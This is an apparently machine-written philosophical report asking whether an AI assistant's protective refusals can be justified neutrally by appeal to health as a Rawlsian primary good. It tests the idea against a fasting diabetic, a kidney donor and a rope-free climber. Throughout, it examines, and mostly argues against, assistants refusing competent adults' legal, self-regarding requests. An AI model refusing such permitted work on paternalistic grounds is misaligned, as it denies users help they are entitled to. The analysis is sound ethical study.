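# Health and survival as all-purpose goods: can an AI assistant's protective refusals be neutral about how to live?

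## The argument that protecting health takes no side

Developers train AI assistants to refuse some requests. The best-known refusals protect other people, as when a user asks for help making a bomb. In this report, a "protective refusal" is one made for the user's own safety, when the user wants help with something that could injure or kill only them.

An obvious objection to protective refusals is that they impose one idea of a good life on somebody who holds another. One reply is that life and health are useful to everybody, whatever their aims, so an assistant that protects them takes no side on how anybody should live. This reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who called goods of this sort "primary goods" and counted health among them.

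AI developers' writing on protective refusals is mixed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, lists three goals, one of which is to prevent "serious harm to users or others". This goal covers harm to the user as well as to other people. The rulebook has a small set of hard rules that no user can override, some of them about direct physical harm, and a larger set of defaults that users can change. A risk that a competent adult takes only with their own health could plausibly fall under either. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper on training models from a written specification, includes a specification that leans towards letting users decide. When a request carries risks that the user may have missed, the assistant should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice", on the ground that users have to live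 with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. So a developer can care about users' safety and still decide against protective refusals.

### Three requests

A man with diabetes intends to keep the Ramadan fast, which means no food or drink from dawn to sunset for a month. He asks an assistant to help him plan his meals, medicine and blood-sugar checks around it. He knows that fasting can push his blood sugar dangerously low or high, but he ranks what he believes is his duty to God above his health.

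A woman wants to give one of her kidneys to a stranger. She asks what tests to expect, how to get fit for surgery, and how to arrange the weeks afterwards. The operation carries a small risk of death and won't benefit her physically, but she ranks saving the stranger above keeping her own body intact.

An experienced climber wants a training plan for an ascent without a rope, on a route where a fall would almost certainly be fatal. The climber values the ascent, and the mastery it takes, more than better odds of a long life.

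All three are competent adults who have their facts right, and each is considering something that is legal where they live. None of them wants to die. Each would choose better health if they didn't have to give up anything they cared about more.

These stipulations matter because most real worry about self-endangerment concerns people they exclude: children, users in a crisis, and users who have misread a dosage. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that language models worded their refusals with the most empathy and apology when the requests were about suicide and self-harm. A refusal to a suicidal user doesn't need to be defended as neutral about how to live, and hardly anyone would defend it that way. Another worry is that an assistant cannot tell a careful climber from a reckless one. OpenAI makes the general point that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. This lack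 of evidence may be a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when it has the evidence and the user still prefers the fast, the donation or the climb.

### Self-regarding risk and paternalism

A self-regarding risk is one that falls wholly or almost wholly on the person who chooses to take it. The idea comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a nineteenth-century defence of individual freedom against government and social pressure. According to the survey article *Paternalism*, Mill held that people should be free to act as they like so long as they do not harm others, and that society has no right to intervene in matters that concern only a person and consenting others. This covers the kidney donor, who cannot operate on herself but has a willing surgeon.

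The definition includes "almost" because hardly any risk stays entirely with one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* gives the example of motorcyclists who ride without helmets. Some people argue that these riders harm others, because their crashes take doctors and hospital beds away from other patients. Critics answer that this defines "harm" so broadly that Mill's principle permits interference it was supposed to forbid. The critics have a point, because if every call on an ambulance counts as harm to others, then so does eating badly, and the term "self-regarding" no longer describes anything. The climber may need a rescue team and the fasting man may end up on a ward, but their risks are still self-regarding in the ordinary sense.

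Paternalism means limiting a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* breaks it into three conditions. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person by doing or omitting something when:

- the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

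A protective refusal easily meets the second and third conditions, but it is less clear that it meets the first. The entry describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. An assistant that declines to write a training plan for a climber is somewhat like the father. The climber is not physically restrained and had no obvious right to the plan. But the entry also counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference, and if assistants become the ordinary way of finding things out, more of what they withhold might fit that description.

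We can ask whether a refusal is neutral without first deciding whether the user was owed help. A refusal could deny the user nothing they were owed and still rest on a partisan view of how to live, just as a librarian might decline to recommend novels out of contempt for fiction.

Two further distinctions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry show which kind of paternalism is at issue. A soft paternalist would stop a man from crossing a damaged bridge only for long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he does know. A weak paternalist interferes with people's means when those means will defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist will also override the ends. Someone who jumps from a window expecting to float has made a mistake about facts, and a weak paternalist may grab him. Someone who jumps because spontaneity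 matters to him has made, at worst, a mistake about values. The three requests leave soft and weak paternalists with nothing to correct, so anyone who refuses them for the user's own good is being paternalistic in the hard and strong senses. (If refusing to help counts as interference at all.)

### Why liberals ask for neutrality

A conception of the good is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, including how different goods rank against one another. De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*, describes such conceptions as more or less consistent sets of beliefs about how one should live, and includes religious and moral commitments and preferences for particular arts and sports. This description is broad enough to cover the decisions to fast, to donate a kidney and to climb.

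Many liberal philosophers hold that the state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, and they most often argue from respect. Reasonable people disagree in good faith about what makes a life go well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports the argument, respecting them means justifying political principles to them on common ground, without relying on anyone's controversial views about the good. *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (Lowry, 2011) identifies two other arguments, both from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. The first is that no life goes better when somebody leads it by values they do not endorse. Kymlicka concedes that this cannot settle everything, because people sometimes come to value what they first did for the wrong reasons. The second is that once a state starts judging ways of life, minority groups have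 to defend theirs in terms set by the mainstream, which fail to convey much of what their practices mean to them.

Perfectionists reject neutrality and think that a state may promote good ways of life even where citizens disagree about which those are. A perfectionist could defend protective refusals simply by saying that a long and healthy life is better than a shorter one that includes climbing without a rope. That may be true, but it is not a neutral defence. People who offer a neutral defence usually do so to avoid making this claim.

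These arguments are about states, and an AI company is not a state. Lowry thinks the case for neutrality has force because political authority is not voluntary. A user who dislikes one assistant, however, can stop using it and try another. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), likewise holds that governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. So a company may owe its users less neutrality than a government owes its citizens, and perhaps none. Some companies still have their own reasons for wanting to be neutral. OpenAI says it would rather not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The reply to the complaint is that protective refusals *are* neutral, which can be true or false whether or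 not anyone had a duty to make them so.

### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

A rule can be neutral in its reasons or in its effects. Justificatory neutrality requires that the reasons for a rule not depend on any contested conception of the good being true or better than others. Neutrality of effect is a much stronger standard, which requires that the rule leave all ways of life equally easy to pursue.

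An example from Patten shows the difference between justificatory neutrality and neutrality of effect. A local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport on it, in a town with plenty of softball players and only a few cricketers. Suppose the authority's only reason is that residents want somewhere to play. That reason does not depend on softball being the better game, so the policy is neutral in its justification. It is not neutral in its effect, because softball is now much easier to play and the cricketers still cannot form a team.

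Almost every policy burdens some ways of life more than others, which is why, as Lowry notes, most prominent defenders of neutrality mean neutrality in the reasons for a policy. So a protective refusal does not stop being neutral just because it burdens climbers more than chess players. To show that it takes sides, a critic has to show that the reasons for it favor some ways of life over others.

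Even so, a neutral reason may not be enough to make a policy fair. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church only because they expect it to make the state more effective, and who take no view on whether its teaching is true. Their reason is neutral in form, but most people would still say that the state had taken sides. Lowry, drawing on Michael Pendlebury, adds that the people a policy burdens most can reasonably find its neutral justification less convincing because of that burden. So even if defenders of protective refusals prove that their justification is neutral, they may not have shown that the refusals are fair.

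### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the defence of protective refusals runs like this:

1. Life and health are useful for any plan of life.
2. A reason that appeals only to goods useful for any plan of life favours no conception of the good.
3. A protective refusal protects the user's life and health.
4. So the justification of a protective refusal is neutral.

The first step is Rawls's idea that health is an all-purpose good, one that helps with nearly any aim. Rawls used the idea in designing just institutions, and Gerald Dworkin later applied it to paternalism. The third step must also assume that protecting life and health is the whole reason for the refusal, or the conclusion does not follow. If a company refused the climber for fear of a lawsuit, its justification might still be neutral, but this argument would not show that.

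The second step has respectable support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism, the common-ground argument for neutrality leaves the state free to promote goods that nobody disputes. Patten similarly allows for services that play a role in almost every conception of the good. A city that sends fire engines to a synagogue does not favour Judaism, since it would send them to any building and presumably everyone wants them. He also includes health care, as a "somewhat less pure" example, because a core of it is useful to people with an extremely broad range of views.

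But the congregation gives up nothing when the fire engine comes, whereas a climber who gets a refusal loses some help with the climb in exchange for safety they had already decided to risk. When two goods conflict like this, somebody has to decide how much each counts against the other, even if one of them is useful for everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public health gives a more ordinary example, taxes on sugary drinks. Some people who pay such a tax know about the risk of diabetes and care about their health, but like sweet drinks enough to accept the risk. They object to how much weight the tax gives health against their enjoyment. To keep the word "only" in the argument's second step, a defender has to show either that a refusal can avoid ranking health against the user's other goods, or that the ranking it uses is itself common ground.

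Different kinds of evidence test different parts of this argument. Company rules and tests of assistants bear on the third step, since they show what reasons developers give and which requests models actually turn down. They can't settle whether a refusal protects anyone, because the man with diabetes may fast anyway, with a worse plan. Surveys of how much life people would trade for other things bear on the second step. If nearly everyone gave health the same weight, a refusal that assumed that weight would rest on a shared view, but if the answers vary widely, it would not. Records of people who gave up safety to help a stranger or climb a mountain also bear on the second step, and have the advantage over surveys that these people actually took the risk.

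Religious practice and court rulings on believers who refuse treatment could count against either of the first two steps. If living longer would not serve a believer's plan of life, then health is not useful for every plan, and the first step is false as stated. If the believer wants to live but wants something else more, the first step still holds and the problem lies with the second. Philosophers writing about primary goods debate the same two steps, particularly whether calling health useful for every plan was ever meant to establish how much it should count.

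## Theory: Rawls on health as a primary good, and his critics

Rawls called health a primary good without settling how much it should count. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he sought principles for the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution, economy and other main institutions. He used primary goods to compare how well off people would be under different arrangements, without the comparison depending on their particular aims. On page 54 of the revised edition, he describes these goods as things "that every rational man is presumed to want", since they normally have a use whatever a person's rational plan of life. Rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth are social primary goods, which institutions distribute. Health and vigour, like intelligence and imagination, are natural primary goods, because institutions influence them but do not control them so directly.

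Rawls then sets health aside and imagines an equal distribution of the social primary goods, the only goods his two principles of justice govern. The first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and freedom of speech. The second permits inequalities of income and authority only if positions are open to all and the inequalities benefit everyone. In the principle's final form, Rawls interprets this last condition as benefiting the worst-off group. Neither principle specifies how much health anyone should secure or what they should give up for it.

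Even for the goods he does distribute, Rawls has to argue separately for how much each one counts. He ranks the basic liberties strictly ahead of economic gains, so that outside exceptional circumstances no rise in income can make up for losing a liberty. He concedes that this ranking looks extreme at first, and he returns to defend it near the end of the book. He needs that defence because liberty and income are both useful for every plan of life, so their usefulness doesn't settle how much each counts.

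The scope of Rawls's principles also makes them hard to apply to an assistant's answers. On page 56 Rawls says that they do not cover the distribution of particular goods to particular people known by name. Someone deciding how to share supplies among needy acquaintances is outside the theory, and he warns that our instincts about such cases may be a poor guide to how institutions should work. An assistant answering one climber closely resembles the case he excludes. A developer could fairly reply that it is writing one rule for millions of strangers, which is closer to designing an institution. But the developer's rule limits which risks people can get help taking, while Rawls's principles are about what institutions make available to people.

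### The thin theory of the good

Rawls derives his list of primary goods from what he calls the thin theory of the good, an account of what is good for a person that assumes as little as possible. On this account, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts. The plan's ends do not have to be admirable, but the plan must meet some modest standards of rationality. It should use effective means to its ends, achieve more of them where it can, and take the route more likely to achieve them.

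Rawls applies this view even to strange cases. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and who supports himself by solving mathematical problems for a fee. If the man really would choose this plan after full reflection, Rawls accepts that counting grass is central to his good, even though we might at first suspect a neurosis.

The theory has to be thin because Rawls uses it before he has any principles of justice. His principles are the ones people would agree to in an imagined situation, the "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains its main feature, the "veil of ignorance", which deprives these people of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their conceptions of the good. They cannot favour their own religion or sport, because they do not know whether they have one.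 They do know that any plan of life will need some liberty and resources, so they try to secure as much of both as they can.

The man who wants to fast, the kidney donor and the climber all pass the thin theory's test, because they have their facts right and have thought about what matters to them. The climb is therefore part of the climber's good, and health is good for the climber only because it serves a plan of life that includes the climb. This is awkward for the defence of protective refusals, because the refusal obstructs the plan that gives health its value. A defender could rightly answer that health also serves the rest of the climber's plan (work, friends, other mountains) and that a fall would end all of it, but the climber has already taken this into account.

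### Rawls's rule for acting on another person's behalf

Rawls discusses paternalism in section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (pages 218 to 220), where he gives primary goods a role. The people in the original position assume that they will be able to manage their own affairs, so they acknowledge no duties to themselves. But they also want to insure themselves in case they turn out to be children, badly injured, mentally disturbed, or prone to foolish impulses. They therefore authorise others to act for them, and the authorisation takes effect "only when we cannot look after our own good".

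Someone who acts on another person's behalf must follow that person's settled preferences and interests, so far as these are not irrational. Primary goods guide the decision only if the person's preferences are unknown. Rawls says that the less we know about someone, the more we should act as we would for ourselves from behind the veil of ignorance, and try to get them what they presumably want whatever else they want. So a paramedic who finds a stranger unconscious should aim to keep him alive and well. If the stranger's wife arrives and explains what he has always said he would want, the paramedic should be guided by that instead.

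For Rawls, a person's later gratitude is not enough to justify paternalism. He imagines two people of different religions, both in full possession of their reason, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's faith. Both would come to accept their new beliefs sincerely. He still forbids the process, because paternalism requires an "evident failure or absence of reason and will" and must respect what we know of the person's more permanent aims. By the same reasoning, even if a climber would be glad at sixty never to have made an ascent, that would not justify an assistant's refusal to help with it.

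These rules do not justify a protective refusal of any of the three requests. None of the users has lost the ability to reason, so no one has authority to act for them. Each has also said what they care about most, so there is no need to fall back on primary goods to decide what is good for them. An assistant often knows much less than this about its user, but Rawls does not treat ignorance about someone as evidence that they cannot look after themselves.

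The phrase "so far as these are not irrational" does not answer this objection, because the thin theory gives no grounds for calling people's preferences irrational just because they would risk death for a climb. Rawls judges a plan rational if it is coherent and would survive reflection, and by that standard the grass-counter is rational. To call the climber irrational, a defender would need a richer view of which ends are worth having, which the defence was supposed to avoid.

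### From what people want to what citizens need

Rawls later changed his account of primary goods. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a restatement of his theory, he says that his earlier book was "at best ambiguous" about where the list of primary goods comes from. Readers had complained that the list seemed to rest entirely on human psychology and needs. He now defines primary goods as things that citizens need "as free and equal persons living a complete life", and he denies that they are simply things it is rational to want, prefer or crave (p. 58).

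The need comes from two abilities that he attributes to citizens and calls "moral powers". One is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. The other is a sense of justice, the ability to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. Citizens need certain conditions and resources to develop and use these abilities, and the revised list has five entries:

- basic rights and liberties
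- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation
- the powers that go with positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

Health isn't one of them.

The first step of the defence is that health is useful for any plan of life. A hermit who welcomed illness as a trial might refute that claim. The new definition makes this step easier to defend, because the claim becomes that people need health to live as free and equal citizens. The hermit is then no longer a counterexample, since he needs some health to vote, argue and change his mind, even if he doesn't want it.

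But this weakens the defence's second step, which covers only goods useful for any plan. What citizens need may be of little use to their actual plans. Rawls accepts this. On page 60 he says that people's shares of primary goods are not meant to approximate their good as any religious or philosophical doctrine describes it, or even as several do jointly. Primary goods are meant to let citizens who disagree about how to live compare their positions and settle their claims on one another.

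A protective refusal, by contrast, is meant to benefit the user. A company that tells the climber that citizens need health is saying something true about the climber's standing in society, but it hasn't shown that the climber would be better off at home. The company could say that it cares only about the user's standing as a citizen, but then it would need to explain why it objects to this threat to that standing and not to others that adults choose for themselves, such as heavy drinking.

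The revised definition also narrows the audience. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that the later Rawls addresses only the citizens of constitutional democracies and relies on their shared political ideas of freedom and equality. In Kis's view, Rawls can therefore no longer argue that constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. A company faces a more practical difficulty, because many people who use its assistant have never lived in a constitutional democracy, and some of them do not think of themselves mainly as free and equal citizens.

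### How Rawls and his followers bring health back in

Although health is missing from the revised list, Rawls does discuss medical care, on pages 173 to 175 of *Justice as Fairness*. He says care helps to secure fair equality of opportunity and keeps people able to take part in society as "normal and fully cooperating" members. This gives him a rough way to rank claims on public money. Treatment that returns sick people to their ordinary lives is very urgent, while cosmetic medicine is "not offhand a need at all". Legislators have to balance health care against society's other expenses, including education, pensions and defence.

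So Rawls does give health a weight, but only as one claim among others on a shared budget. That weight doesn't transfer well to the three requests. The donor expects to be back at work some weeks after the operation, so the standard of normal cooperation captures little of what she is giving up. The climber might die and stop cooperating altogether, but Rawls was ranking what people may ask of one another, and the climber isn't asking anyone for treatment.

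Rawls took this approach from the philosopher Norman Daniels, who had brought health into the theory through fair equality of opportunity. This principle requires that people with similar talents and motivation have similar prospects, whatever class they are born into. Daniels argued that ill health reduces the range of things a person could normally do in their society, and that justice therefore requires health care. This is a good argument for providing health care, but people are free to decline an opportunity. If a woman qualifies as a lawyer and then becomes a potter, nobody has treated her unjustly, and the same is true of a climber who could have had a long life but preferred to risk it.

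Daniels considered adding health to the list of social primary goods but decided against it. Fishman and MacKay, in *Rawlsian Justice and the Social Determinants of Health*, report his two reasons. He feared that the list would grow long and take in goods that free and equal citizens do not need. He also thought that including health would force legislators to trade it off against income, wealth and positions of authority. This second reason implies that listing health would create the further problem of how much health is worth giving up for other goods, and could not solve it.

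Fishman and MacKay think Rawlsians should face those trade-offs. They start from evidence that social position affects health. Between 2001 and 2014, American men in the richest 1 per cent could expect to live 14.6 years longer than men in the poorest 1 per cent. A study followed male British civil servants, all of whom had access to the National Health Service, for up to 28 years and found higher death rates in the lower grades. Major risk factors explained only about a third of the difference.

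Fishman and MacKay treat health the way Rawls treated self-respect. No government can give people self-respect, so Rawls put its "social bases", the features of institutions that help people to have it, on his list of primary goods. Fishman and MacKay add the "social bases of health", the features of the basic structure that contribute to people's health. They argue that people in the original position would then choose an extra principle of justice, requiring inequalities in these social bases to be arranged to improve the health of those at the bottom of the social gradient.

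Two details of Fishman and MacKay's proposal count against using it to defend protective refusals. First, they distinguish the social policies that shape people's income, education and occupation from downstream factors such as diet and exercise. Their new primary good covers roughly the policies and leaves out personal behaviour, which includes rope-free climbing. Second, although they want Rawls's theory to take health far more seriously, they rank their principle above his second principle but below his first, which protects basic liberties such as freedom of conscience.

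An assistant that declines to plan a fast does not take away anybody's freedom of conscience in Rawls's sense, because Rawls is talking about the public rules of a society. The user can still fast. But someone defending the refusal as neutral will not find a neutral way of weighing health in the Rawlsian tradition that puts it above religious duty.

### The charge that primary goods suit some lives better than others

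Critics questioned the list's neutrality soon after Rawls published it. Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that the idea of primary goods is biased towards individualism and against conceptions of the good that depend on relationships between people. In the same year Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, objected to the assumption that everyone prefers more primary goods to fewer. As Adrian Piper summarises it in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a person might step out from behind the veil of ignorance, discover that she is a socialist, and find that she has helped choose a society built on a preference for more wealth over less.

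Piper points out that both objections treat the people behind the veil as continuing persons who will later live in the society they chose and may regret their choice. That reading of Rawls's thought experiment is debatable. The question does not arise with a real user, because the climber already knows what they care about when they ask for the training plan.

Kis makes the charge more precise. The people behind the veil know only that they want as many primary goods as they can get, which is a sensible goal only if none of them will turn out to have a stronger preference that conflicts with it. Rawls says he assumes nothing restrictive about people's conceptions of the good except that they are rational. Kis thinks he has also excluded, without saying so, everyone who would give up a primary good for something they value more. If the primary good is health, this excludes the fasting man,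 the donor and the climber.

Kis also separates two claims that Rawls needs: that everyone would want the goods on the list, and that everyone would want the same mix of them. The first claim is more plausible for health than for wealth. Schwartz's socialist might not want a larger fortune even as a gift, but hardly anybody would turn down better health if they had to give up nothing for it. The charge of bias is therefore weak against the claim that health is useful for any plan. It is stronger against the claim that everyone would want the same mix, because people who all want health can still disagree about how much of it to give up for a pilgrimage or a summit. An assistant that refuses to help someone make that exchange has taken a position on the right mix.

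Kis considers three ways to defend the neutrality of primary goods. One, from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, applies even better to health than to money. Buchanan argues that rational people know their conception of the good could be mistaken, so they should protect their ability to revise it and keep resources for whatever they may come to value. A defender of protective refusals could say that survival is the most important of these resources, because a climber who dies can no longer revise their conception of the good.

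Kis answers with an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is one of working hard and giving away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that he may become a hedonist in old age. According to Buchanan's argument, he should save for that possibility, but then he could not live by his present convictions as closely as he thinks he should. Kis concludes that saving would side against the man's present beliefs, so it would not be neutral between the two sets of beliefs. Some people go further and limit what their future selves can do. Kis recalls Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and to have become a conservative by then. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke.

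Kis probably overstates his case. A person can hold a belief firmly and still hedge a little, as a climber does by never soloing a route in the rain. Death also prevents revision more completely than poverty does, because the ascetic could start earning again while he is still fit to work. So Buchanan's argument gives even a committed climber a reason to value survival. But the strength of that reason depends on how much weight the climber should give a possible future self against the present one, and people with different conceptions of the good will disagree about that. The donor, for example, might think that a life spent guarding against changes of heart is a rather poor one.

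Another defence of neutrality draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who tests moral principles by comparing the burdens they place on different people. If one arrangement burdens somebody much more than the alternative would burden anybody else, that person has a reasonable complaint. Kis objects that we cannot measure these burdens neutrally, because what matters is whose frustration is justified, not whose is more intense, and the parties disagree about whose is justified. The difficulty is worse with protective refusals, because both burdens fall on the same person. If an assistant helps a climber with a dangerous ascent, the climber faces the danger, and if it refuses, the climber loses the ascent. There is no second person to compare the climber with, so whoever weighs the burdens must use either the climber's own values or somebody else's.

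Charles Taylor, in *The diversity of goods* (1982), gives another reason to doubt that everyone's goods can be measured on a single neutral scale. He argues that people regard some goals, such as integrity or charity, as higher than ordinary goals like comfort and wealth, and think they ought to sacrifice the ordinary ones for them. They do not see a higher goal as one preference among many, and recognising it as higher is part of achieving it. Taylor doesn't discuss health here, but the fasting man fits his description well. Somebody who tells the man that his fast is worth, say, a 2 per cent risk of ending up in hospital but not a 5 per cent risk has misunderstood what he thinks he is doing. The man may be wrong, and higher goals may not always deserve priority, but anyone who treats his fast as just another item to weigh against his blood sugar is disagreeing with him about what the fast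 is.

Taylor suspects that philosophers favour some goods because they are easier to agree on. He compares this to a drunk looking for his key under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it somewhere else. Health is one of these goods. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good, which makes it attractive for a company to appeal to.

### Rawls's reply, and goods that their owner wants to risk

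Rawls replied to the charge of bias in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) and kept reworking the reply for years. Part of the reply clarifies his use of "wealth", which refers to all-purpose means with an exchange value that people can turn into whatever they are after, rather than to riches or wanting to be better off than the neighbours. A monastery has to buy flour and mend its roof, so a fair share of wealth is useful to the monks even if they despise luxury.

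In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls already allows that some people might turn out not to want more primary goods, for religious or other reasons. He still thinks it rational to ask for a larger share from behind the veil of ignorance, because nobody has to accept more than they wish. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988) returns to the charge that a liberal theory of justice is arbitrarily biased towards individualism. In *Justice as Fairness*, he no longer claims that primary goods strike a fair balance between conceptions of the good. He says instead that they are fair to free and equal citizens, who can use them to pursue any conception of the good compatible with justice (p. 61).

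This is a fairly convincing answer about distribution. If a government gives everybody the same income and one citizen thinks money is corrupting, she can give hers away. She has lost nothing, and nobody has told her how to live. Kis would still object that the economy around her may suit some ways of life better than others. But her complaint is weak compared with that of someone who needed the money and did not get it.

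Rawls's answer depends on people being free to decline primary goods they don't want, and a protective refusal takes that freedom away. The company withholds help because the climber has chosen less safety, rather than offering more safety that the climber could decline. Somebody who makes sure that a monk has an income does him no wrong. But if they then refuse, for his own good, to help him give it away, he has a complaint that Rawls's reply doesn't answer.

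The point about exchange value also causes trouble for the defence. An all-purpose means is useful because people can spend it on their purposes, so money that nobody could ever spend would not be an all-purpose good. People use up health too, though the exchange is less exact, when they work night shifts, bear children or play rugby into their forties. The donor is using some of hers to save a stranger's life. If health is valuable because it serves any plan, its value depends partly on people being able to use it up, and an assistant that helps only with plans that leave health intact is treating it as valuable for some other reason.

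A defender can reply that the climber is risking all of their health, not just some of it, and that a friend might reasonably object to that. This is the best argument for refusing the climber, but it is much weaker against the fast or the donation, where the likely harm is small. It is still an argument about how much survival should count against the ascent. Rawls did not intend his reply to answer that question, because he left people to decide for themselves what to do with their fair share.

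A defender of protective refusals could also appeal to Rawls's veil of ignorance. As Kis explains, Rawls expects people behind the veil to be extremely cautious and to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who did not know whether they would be a climber or a chess player might therefore want assistants to refuse dangerous requests, since a permissive assistant could help to get them killed.

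This argument for the cautious assistant works only if death is the worst outcome for everybody. Some believers think failing in a duty to God is worse, and anyone behind the veil might turn out to be one of them. In his passage on paternalism, Rawls says that people behind the veil want to protect "their final ends and beliefs whatever these are", so they let others overrule them only when their reason has failed. To prefer the cautious assistant, they would have to know how bad death is compared with everything else they might care about, which they can't know behind the veil.

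## Theory: from a useful good to a reason for restricting choice

In Rawls's theory, the fact that health is a primary good is not enough to justify overruling an adult whose reason is working. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) comes closer to allowing this. Dworkin asks when a society may restrict people's actions for their own good, and part of his answer is that some goods, such as health, are useful whatever a person wants. He also raises a serious objection to this idea, and his attempt to answer it shows what a defender of protective refusals would have to prove.

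The essay is about coercive laws, such as those that make motorcyclists wear helmets, whereas an assistant that declines to help coerces nobody. But in *Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts* (1988), Dworkin accepts that paternalism outside the law needs a broader definition. One of his examples is a professor who refuses to recommend a doctoral student to a certain university because the student would be "out of his league" there. Dworkin counts the refusal as paternalistic even though the student can still apply, just as the climber can still climb. His conditions for justified paternalism are therefore relevant to assistants too, although a refusal restricts people less than a law does.

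### Consent as insurance

Dworkin begins with Mill's absolute ban on paternalism and finds two arguments for it in *On Liberty*. One is that people usually know their own interests better than officials do, so interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin thinks this supports only a presumption against paternalism. The other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of being an independent person, however unwise the choice. Dworkin thinks even this argument allows some paternalism, because Mill would not let anyone sell himself into slavery and so give up all his later choices. The narrow principle Dworkin draws from this example is that we may restrict a person's freedom to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person.

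To justify anything more, Dworkin turns to consent. In his example, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Few people have consented to a helmet law in that way. But Dworkin suggests that fully rational people, knowing that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or muddled, would take out "social insurance policies" by agreeing in advance to let others protect them in certain situations. Since this comes close to giving others unlimited authority, he wants carefully defined limits on it.

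Dworkin thinks health is one of the first things such a policy would cover, because any person would want it to pursue their own good, "no matter how that good is conceived". People already argue for compulsory schooling this way, since a child who sees no point in reading will need it for almost anything she goes on to do. He says we could agree to have others promote such goods even when we do not recognise them as goods at the time.

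This works for the schoolchild, but the climber already recognises health as a good and objects only to what must be given up for it. Dworkin illustrates the difficulty with a Christian Scientist, a member of a church that traditionally relies on prayer instead of medicine, who refuses a blood transfusion. Keeping "impure substances" out of his body may matter more to him than staying alive. If people can value something above life itself, the fact that everybody wants health does not show that everybody would agree to protect it whatever they had to give up. Dworkin concludes that the hard problem is whether we can make sense of somebody "irrationally attaching weights to competing values".

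### The man who will not wear a seat belt

To show that we can, Dworkin describes a man who knows how likely he is to be hurt without a seat belt, and how badly. The man says that fastening the belt every time he gets into the car is such a nuisance that it outweighs the risk. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing irrational. (He admits that he doesn't wear a seat belt either, but he puts that down to weakness of will, because he gives the nuisance the same weight as everybody else and then ignores his own calculation.)

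Dworkin assumes that the man has the life plans of an average person, does not secretly want to hurt himself, and is not the sort who likes to "live dangerously". On these assumptions, he predicts that we could find an inconsistency somewhere in the man's calculations; he does not argue that safety is simply worth more than convenience. Perhaps the man gets out of bed to check that he has locked the front door, which is more trouble than fastening a seat belt and protects him from something less bad.

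This gives "incorrect weight" a fairly neutral meaning, because it compares the man's weights only with one another. But the example is convincing because it assumes an average man, and so it doesn't cover the climber, who may have chosen jobs, homes and friends around climbing for fifteen years. The climber's weights might be consistent with one another.

Dworkin also offers a test based on hindsight. If the man were badly injured in a crash, he would admit that wearing a seat belt would not have been so bad. Dworkin concedes that this stretches the idea of a mistake about consequences to include a prediction about how the man will later evaluate what happened to him. The test also considers only people who are injured. A man who drives unbelted for fifty years without injury may look back with satisfaction, and an investor may regret a good bet because it lost money.

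People's values also change over time. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson imagines young adults who start smoking because it suits their image of themselves, and who know that older people tend to regret having started. The older people give more weight to health and less to style, but they are no better informed about smoking, and we would need a further reason to call their weighting correct. Rawls held that later gratitude is not enough to justify paternalism. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, it is not always necessary either, because we can stop a man at an unsafe bridge without doing wrong even if he goes on condemning us. Later regret or gratitude can be evidence of what someone cares about, but does not settle how much they ought to care about it.

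In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks where the standard for calling a value judgment mistaken comes from. In one of his cases, Mr. R. is paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident and a few days later asks to have his ventilator disconnected. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to keep him on the ventilator is relying on values that Mr. R. has long held. In another case, a physician relies on a standard from outside the patient, giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness against her wishes because society thinks her religion is false.

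Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easier to justify when the standard comes from the person's own values, and easiest when the person could come to accept it by thinking things over. But he adds that if Mr. R. has talked about his situation over a long period and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

So we can define an "incorrect weight" as one that conflicts with the person's own deeper or more coherent values, which doesn't require a view of the good. That definition would justify some refusals, but not refusals of the three requests. To call those users' weights incorrect, a company would need an external standard, and any such standard would include a view about how to live.

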